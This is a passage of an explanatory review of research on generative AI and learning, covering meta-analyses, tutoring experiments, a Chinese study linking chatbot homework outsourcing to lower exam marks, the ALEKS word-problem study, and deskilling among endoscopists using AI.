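Several meta-analyses, which combine many studies into one average, report much larger benefits than the experiments above. *The effectiveness of GAI-assisted teaching methods in medical education* pools practical exam scores from 50 studies and finds a gain of 1.48 standard deviations, enough to lift an average student to about the 93rd percentile. Contractor and Reyes cite a median effect of 0.10 across 747 randomised trials of educational programmes, and 0.29 for structured tutoring by people. A gain five times that of human tutoring is reason to question what the studies measured.

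Measured performance often partly reflects the AI's own work, because some studies let students use AI during the test. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies of people learning to program. In the seven that tested students without AI, the combined effect was −0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the other three, the AI group kept its assistant during the exam, and the effect was 0.76. The average across all ten is 0.14, but it mixes the two test conditions and doesn't estimate the effect in either.

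Only four of those ten studies were true experiments, so in the other six the groups might have differed from the start, for instance because one class had a more enthusiastic teacher. *Does Generative Artificial Intelligence Improve Students’ Higher-Order Thinking?* also mixes experiments with weaker designs and reports an effect of 0.61. Students who were good at managing their own learning gained far more (0.86) than those who weren't (0.28). That gap fits the uneven gains at Middlebury, but these results don't show that AI access caused all of the improvement.

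*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant difference between studies that used different measurement tools, but that is separate from whether students could use AI while being measured. For maths, Strohmaier, Bödefeld and Reinhold (2026) report an effect of 0.31 from 15 studies in *LLAMA LIMA*, with a plausible range of 0.06 to 0.58. They plan to keep updating the figure, but the first version included too few studies to examine what made the effect larger or smaller.

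In May 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan published a prominent meta-analysis of 51 studies, which concluded that ChatGPT improved students' learning. The journal, *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*, which shares a publisher with *Nature*, has since retracted it, according to 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education*. The retraction removes a reason to believe in large gains, but it isn't evidence that ChatGPT harms learning.

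Contractor and Reyes avoided the main problem by including only randomised experiments in which students took the test without AI and the comparison group had no AI. They found 13 besides their own, and the average effect across all of them was a gain of 0.18 standard deviations, equivalent to moving a student from the 50th to the 57th percentile. This is the most relevant pooled figure, but it combines results from very different tools. In one of the larger trials, pupils in Sierra Leone gained 0.26 standard deviations when their teachers built a guided version of Google's Gemini into half of their maths lessons.

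### What separates a gain from a loss

An ordinary chatbot does not always reduce learning. In the experiments that Contractor and Reyes collected, results with ordinary chatbots ran from −0.19 in the Turkish maths lessons to 0.67 among 187 dental students in Wuhan, who had ChatGPT as well as training videos. To find out what makes the difference, researchers have to assign different kinds of AI access by chance. Besides the Turkish experiment, four of the studies in that collection did so. In one of them, pupils at a Chinese high school got AI help with physics, and either chose the type of feedback themselves or left the choice to the system. Neither group did significantly better in the exam than pupils without AI. The other three, by Bassner, Hou, Fischer and their respective colleagues, appear below with the Turkish experiment. The figures are in standard deviations and compare each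 group with students who had no AI:

| Study | Students | Freer access | More structured access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, maths | 839 | Open chatbot: −0.19 | Tutor with hints and correct solutions: −0.01 |
| Bassner and colleagues, programming | 275 | ChatGPT: −0.01 | Tutor designed to guide students: −0.07 |
| Hou and colleagues, engineering | 95 | AI assistant: 0.09 | Same assistant with a framework for prompting: 0.86 |
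| Fischer and colleagues, economics | 334 | Tutor from the start: 0.34 | Tutor after ten minutes of reading: 0.13 |

Structure helped in the first and third studies, made little difference in the second and may have hurt in the fourth. Hou and colleagues found a large effect, but each of their three groups had only about 30 students, and the effect may well shrink in a bigger trial. The fourth study does not support the common advice to try alone before asking, although if its groups were equal in size, the difference between 0.34 and 0.13 could be due to chance. Reading for ten minutes is also different from attempting a problem, and perhaps only the attempt helps.

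The evidence for giving hints instead of answers therefore comes from one large experiment that changed two things at once. A smaller experiment found no benefit from a guiding tutor. The evidence for asking for explanations comes mainly from people who chose to ask for them. Hou and colleagues came closest to randomising that choice, by using a prompting framework that changes what students request. A cleaner experiment would give everyone the same accurate chatbot, have it withhold final answers from a random half, and test both halves a month later.

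A gain from AI can also become a loss if students use it to spend less time on a task. At Middlebury, students spent about 33 minutes on the task with or without AI, probably because they had little else to do in the laboratory. Contractor and Reyes warn that their result therefore describes learning per minute. Students without AI improved by 25.7 percentage points between the first and second tests, and AI access raised that improvement by 6.7 points to 32.4. If learning builds up steadily over the session, a student with AI could stop about a fifth earlier and still learn as much as one without it. But in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) found that Chinese pupils who took up AI spent 30 percent less time on their homework. If Middlebury students with AI cut their time by that much and learned at the same steady rate, they would improve by about 23 points,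 less than students without AI.

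## Skill loss over months and years

The Chinese finding about homework time comes from a study that followed students for much longer than any of the experiments. Strömberg and colleagues used up to 30 months of school records for 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12, 90 percent of secondary enrolment in one county in central China. In June 2025, the local education bureau asked the students when they had first used generative AI. Almost none had used it in 2022, but about 80 percent had by the time of the survey.

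Within about six months of starting to use AI, students' homework scores rose by 18 percent and the time they spent on each assignment fell from 64 to 45 minutes. Over the same period, their marks in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20 percent. Both score changes are percentages of the average mark among students not using AI.

Losses on the entrance exams took longer to build up. Students who had started using a chatbot at least two years earlier scored 24 percent lower on the high-school entrance exam and 18 percent lower on the college entrance exam. Most users had started more recently, and the average loss across all users was 7 percent on each exam. A slower decline makes sense because the entrance exams cover several years of work, and a student who first used a chatbot in January 2025 had learned most of the syllabus without one.

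### How the comparison works

Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so the researchers relied on a method called difference-in-differences. It compares the change among people who start doing something with the change among people who don't. Here is an example with invented exam marks:

| Students | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start using AI | 102 | 85 | −17 |
| Never use AI | 100 | 103 | +3 |

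The estimated effect of AI is −17 − 3 = −20 points. The 17-point drop among students who started using AI understates the loss, since marks were otherwise rising, perhaps because the later exam was easier. The 18-point gap between the two groups at the end also understates it, because the AI users began two points ahead. Strömberg and colleagues made this calculation separately for students who started in different months, then averaged the results.

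The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that the students who started using AI would also have gained three points without it. This can't be observed directly, but the two groups' marks had moved almost identically over the ten months before adoption and differed by only about 0.2 percent.

A shared history doesn't rule out a sudden event that leads a student to use AI and also lowers her marks. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* gives the example of parents who leave home to work elsewhere, whose child might fall behind as a result and turn to a chatbot to cope. Strömberg and colleagues reply that marks fell by more than 20 percent over six months for only five students who weren't using AI, so such events can't explain much of the result. That is a good argument, but the number is surprisingly low. Illness and family trouble are common enough that one might expect more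 than five such falls among thousands of teenagers.

Teachers wrote the monthly exams, so the exams may have changed as more students used AI. But the loss was about 23 percent on exams that were identical across the county.

### How the researchers identified outsourcing

The records don't show what students asked AI to do, so Strömberg and colleagues inferred it from the time between opening an assignment on the school's platform and submitting it. Students without AI generally needed at least 50 minutes, and those who took longer tended to get better marks for both homework and exams. More than half of the AI users finished in 20 to 50 minutes. This group's homework scores were very high, about what a chatbot would get on similar questions, but their exam scores were very low.

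The researchers classed anyone who finished homework in under 50 minutes as outsourcing it, and anyone who finished in under 45 minutes as fully outsourcing it. By these definitions, 81 percent of students who had used AI for more than five months were outsourcing their homework, and 50 percent were fully outsourcing it.

AI users who took 50 to 65 minutes did about as well in exams as non-users who took the same time. They also got higher homework scores, which suggests they did use AI for it. Their exam marks before they started using AI were about average, so they weren't simply the strongest students. One explanation is that they still worked through the problems and used AI to check an answer or explain a step.

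They may also have differed in ways that exam marks don't capture. For example, a parent who sits with a child during homework could both keep her working for an hour and help her learn. Making every student spend an hour on homework therefore might not produce the same results, as the researchers acknowledge. The time measure is also imperfect, because a student who copies an answer in two minutes and leaves the page open while she watches a video will appear to have worked the whole time.

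Losses rose with reported AI use, from 5 percent among students who used it for up to an hour a week to 30 percent among those who used it for five hours or more. Outsourcing also makes homework a poor guide to learning. Among AI users with above-average homework scores, higher scores went with lower exam marks, so some of the students with the best homework scores were among those learning least.

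### Doubts about the dates and the size of the loss

Henkel (2026) lists self-reported AI use as a limitation of *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?* Students had to recall when they had started using AI, which was up to nearly three years earlier. Teachers told them to check when they had registered for each app, but the researchers don't know how many did. If students had generally given dates that were too late, their marks should have started to fall before those dates, but no such early fall appeared.

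The earliest start dates are harder to believe. One analysis follows students who said they started in October 2022, but OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until the end of November. Doubao, one of the most popular chatbots in the county, came out in August 2023. Some students may have used earlier, weaker tools, but these would have been much less useful for homework. The entrance-exam losses of 24 and 18 percent are less certain than the loss on monthly exams because they depend on students who said they had started by June 2023, when few students used AI and the best-known Chinese chatbots were new or didn't yet exist.

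The size of the loss is another reason for caution. Average exam marks fell by 20 percent, or 1.4 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 8th percentile. The World Bank article calls this extraordinarily large for education research and compares it with a gain of 0.31 standard deviations from AI tutoring in Nigeria.

Part of the explanation is that students' averages across seven to nine subjects vary less than their marks in any one subject, so the same fall looks larger in standard deviations. In maths alone, the loss was 22 percent, or 0.84 standard deviations. Strömberg and colleagues point out that the Turkish experiment by Bastani and colleagues found a similar percentage loss (17 percent), but that loss was only 0.19 standard deviations.

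The time saved also seems too small to explain the loss. Students spent 2.2 to 2.8 fewer hours a week on homework, only 5 or 6 percent of their total study time. The researchers suggest that students outsourced other schoolwork too, and that those who skipped practice learned less from later lessons.

The results by subject are also puzzling. Students lost most in the social sciences (27 percent on average), although only 30 to 40 percent reported using AI for subjects other than maths and English. About 80 percent of all students used AI, so at most half of these users could have used it for a subject such as geography. If the whole loss came from those students, they must have lost about 54 percent on average. Either AI use in one subject harmed learning in others, students underreported their use, or something besides AI lowered their marks.

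The loss has also shrunk over time. Students who had used AI for five months had lost about 25 percent in early 2023 but 16 percent in June 2025. It also shrank among students who reported starting in October 2022, so a change in who used AI doesn't explain the decline. Strömberg and colleagues think students or teachers may have adapted. If so, the early figures overstate what a student starting today would lose. But the doubtful early dates also affect this comparison, so the trend may not be reliable.

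Teachers could easily miss a fall in marks caused by AI, especially if it were much smaller than the study estimates. Each teacher usually sees a student's marks in only one subject, and marks in a single subject fairly often fall by 20 percent over six months without AI.

### Problems a chatbot can solve and problems it can't

An American study, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller loss. It did not survey students but used records from ALEKS, an online maths platform with more than four million students a year. The researchers compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require students to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen.

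This is another difference-in-differences comparison, with graph problems in place of the students who never used AI. If students had become less diligent in general, they should have spent less time on both kinds of problem. Instead, time on graph problems stayed stable while time on word problems fell. The table shows the relative change over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, from a total of 3.2 million practice records covering 2015 to 2025:

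| Level | Time on word problems, relative to graph problems |
|---|---|
| College | −26.9% |
| High school | −31.3% |
| Middle school | −9.0% |
| Grade 5 | No detectable change |

The researchers then looked at tests that colleges use to place new students in maths courses. Students' time on word problems fell by 11.6 percent relative to graph problems when nobody supervised the test, but didn't change under supervision. If students had simply become faster at word problems, their time should have fallen in both settings.

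The researchers measured learning with 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions in supervised tests. After eleven quarters, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem had fallen by 25 percent relative to graph problems. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so if 80 percent of answers were right, the odds would be 4 to 1. A 25 percent fall would make them 3 to 1, or 75 percent right. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* instead describes a fall from 80 to 60 percent, which would cut the odds by more than 60 percent.

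In unsupervised tests, the odds of getting a word problem right rose by 85 percent. It is hard to think of a change in teaching that would make students worse at word problems only in supervised tests. AI use explains both the supervised decline and the unsupervised rise.

The evidence on learning is weaker than the evidence on time. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 2 percent to a 44 percent fall in the odds, so the true loss could be negligible. The test records begin in the third quarter of 2020, so the comparison period before ChatGPT fell largely within the pandemic. The practice and test records come from different groups of students, so the researchers can't show that the students who rushed their practice were the ones who later did badly. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

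A loss of about five percentage points is much smaller than the Chinese estimate, but the two aren't directly comparable because the ALEKS figure includes students who never used AI, while the Chinese one covers only those who did. Researchers may struggle to repeat the ALEKS comparison, since newer models can read graphs and agents can operate a web page.

### Navigation apps and search engines

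There is a longer record of skill loss with older tools, such as satellite navigation. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 regular drivers in virtual environments. Those who had used GPS more over their lives did worse when they had to find their own way. When 13 of the drivers were retested three years later, those who had used GPS more in the meantime showed a steeper decline in spatial memory.

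The heavier users had not reported a worse sense of direction, which is some evidence that they didn't turn to navigation apps because they already got lost easily. But people can misjudge their sense of direction, and the sample had only 13 people. In a sample that small, a correlation must be strong, about 0.55 or more, to be statistically significant by the usual standard, and chance can easily exaggerate a correlation that large.

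Following an app can also keep people from learning a route. In *Wayfinding with a GPS-based mobile navigation system*, Ishikawa and colleagues (2008) had people walk routes in a city. Those who used the device later drew less accurate sketch maps than those who had been shown the route. They had paid less attention to the streets, but their sense of direction had not necessarily got worse. Paying less attention is reasonable for a visitor who won't return, but less so for a student who has just moved to the city.

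The best-known work on search engines is *Google Effects on Memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011), which reported four experiments. In one, people who had just faced difficult trivia questions were slower to name the colour of computer-related words, as if the questions had made them think of looking up the answers. Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated this experiment and 20 other social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. Thirteen of the 21 replicated, but the colour-naming experiment did not.

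Another of the four experiments has held up better. People typed trivia statements into a computer, and those who believed the computer would erase the statements remembered more of them than those who believed it would save them. Schooler and Storm (2021) reproduced the effect, but only when people had reason to think saving was reliable. So people seem to put less effort into remembering what they expect to find again. Neither experiment showed that years of using search engines weaken memory in general.

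### Endoscopists after routine AI use

Doctors provide a more direct test of skill loss because they had the skill before AI arrived. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. AI software can highlight possible adenomas on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after.

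Before the endoscopists began using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unassisted procedures (28.4 percent). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 unassisted procedures (22.4 percent), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later procedures.

Once the centres had AI, they randomly assigned procedures to be done with or without it, according to The Hospitalist. Otherwise, doctors might have saved AI for difficult patients or left it off when they were in a hurry. But random assignment doesn't make patients from before and after AI was introduced comparable. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the mix of cases, the season or a longer trend could also explain the fall.

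Unlike the Chinese study, this one had no comparison group that never received AI. If detection rates at similar hospitals without AI had fallen by three points over the same months, only half of the six-point fall would be left to explain. The fall was larger at centres that started with higher detection rates, which surprised the researchers. Chance may explain some of that, since a centre that has an unusually good three months is likely to do less well in the next three, with or without AI.

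Even if AI caused the whole fall, three months is a short time to lose a skill built over years. The endoscopists may have got used to waiting for the software to highlight something and searched less carefully when it was off. That would be closer to complacency than to deskilling, and a reminder or a few weeks without AI might reverse it. Patients would still have been worse off, but hospitals would need a different remedy from the one for doctors who could no longer recognise an adenoma.

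*Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians who used AI. A single before-and-after study is weak evidence of how much skill doctors lose, though it is a good reason to keep measuring their detection without AI.

### Losing a skill and never gaining it

Most of the school evidence seems to be about students failing to learn a skill, such as solving word problems, rather than losing one they already had. In the Chinese data, students who had only recently started using AI lost little on the entrance exams, which include a lot of material taught earlier. They should have lost more if AI had quickly weakened what they already knew. The losses were larger among students who had used AI while studying more of the syllabus.

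The ALEKS result may also reflect missed learning, although the researchers describe it as a decline in retention. If a student pastes her practice problems into a chatbot, ALEKS may mark a skill she never learned as mastered and move her on. When she fails a supervised question on that skill months later, she may appear to have forgotten it.

An experienced writer who lets AI draft everything for a year has probably kept more skill than she notices. Hermann Ebbinghaus showed in the 1880s that people relearn material faster than they first learned it, even when they can't recall it. The writer also remembers writing well, so she may notice the decline. Rismanchian told Jill Barshay of The Hechinger Report that after several months of using ChatGPT to polish his English, "I realized that I cannot write anymore." He stopped using it for writing but kept using it for coding.

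A 13-year-old who has never planned an essay alone has no earlier skill to regain and may not know that anything is missing. In the Chinese study, students in grades 7 to 9 lost 24 percent on monthly exams, compared with 17 percent for those in grades 10 to 12. Age may not explain the difference, because teachers reported that older students had more supervised work and tighter limits on AI. The ALEKS fifth-graders showed no change, which also suggests that opportunity matters as well as age.

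Beginners don't always learn less when they train with AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared the later independent work of six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI scored better on quality measures. Beginners may learn what to look for by seeing the software highlight adenomas. With only six doctors, though, one or two talented trainees could account for the difference.

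### The case for letting some skills go

Handing off one mental task can make another easier. Storm and Stone (2015), in *Saving-Enhanced Memory*, had people study one computer file and then a second. People remembered more of the second file if they had been able to save the first. The benefit disappeared when they couldn't rely on the saved copy. A student who keeps her shifts in a calendar she trusts may likewise find it easier to concentrate on a lecture.

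Calculators are the usual example of a fear of skill loss that proved exaggerated. Hembree and Dessart (1986) combined 79 studies and found that using calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally improved average students' pencil-and-paper skills. The exception was grade 4, where sustained use seemed to hold back basic skills. Ellington (2003) combined 54 studies and found no harm to the development of mathematical skills, even when students took tests without calculators.

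These results describe calculators in lessons that teachers had planned, so they don't show what happens when children do all their arithmetic by machine at home. The grade 4 exception also fits the concern about beginners. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that chatbots differ from calculators more fundamentally. A student using a calculator still has to decide what to multiply and whether the answer makes sense, while a chatbot can make those decisions too. The argument is reasonable, but their study had no data on calculators. A student can also use a chatbot for arithmetic alone, so the difference depends partly on what she asks for.

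Some skills are no longer worth the time they take to maintain. Few people regret that engineers can't use a slide rule, and a student who forgets how to format a bibliography by hand loses very little. Even the Chinese students gained at least two free hours in a week that included about 43 hours of study, a benefit that exam marks don't measure. If they spent those hours asleep or with friends, some may have thought it a fair exchange. But their marks fell in every subject, so they don't seem to have used the time to learn something else the exams covered.

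It can also be hard to know in advance which skills will matter. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching midshipmen to navigate by the stars, then brought the subject back in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. The navy needs some sailors who can do this, though not all of them.

### Telling a harmless loss from a harmful one

A lower score without AI shows that someone is worse at a task alone. Whether that matters depends partly on how often she will have to do it alone. Suppose AI raises the Polish endoscopists' detection rate from 28.4 to 36.4 percent when it is on, while their rate without it falls to 22.4 percent. The 36.4 is invented for this example. If they use AI in a share *s* of procedures, their overall rate is

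36.4*s* + 22.4(1 − *s*)

This is higher than the original 28.4 percent when *s* is above about 0.43. A hospital that uses AI in nine out of ten procedures would find more adenomas overall despite the loss of skill, while one that uses it in three out of ten would find fewer. The calculation assumes that the software keeps working as well as it does now and that doctors still notice when it is wrong. To check the second assumption, researchers would have to record how often doctors find adenomas that the software misses, before and after the doctors get used to using it.

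Studies of students should test both the outsourced skill and later skills that depend on it. If a student gets slower at long division but no worse at algebra, the loss is probably harmless. But a student who can't follow algebra because she never understood fractions has been harmed, even if she always has a chatbot. Researchers could test for this harm by randomly assigning classes to learn one topic with or without AI, then teaching them all a later topic that depends on it. They could also give the weaker students a few weeks of practice without AI. If those students caught up quickly, the damage would be easy to repair.

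Such research could follow students who took the college entrance exam in the Chinese county in June 2025 and went straight to college. They are now in their second year, and their marks could show whether those who lost ground on the exam have recovered, provided that the colleges test them without AI.
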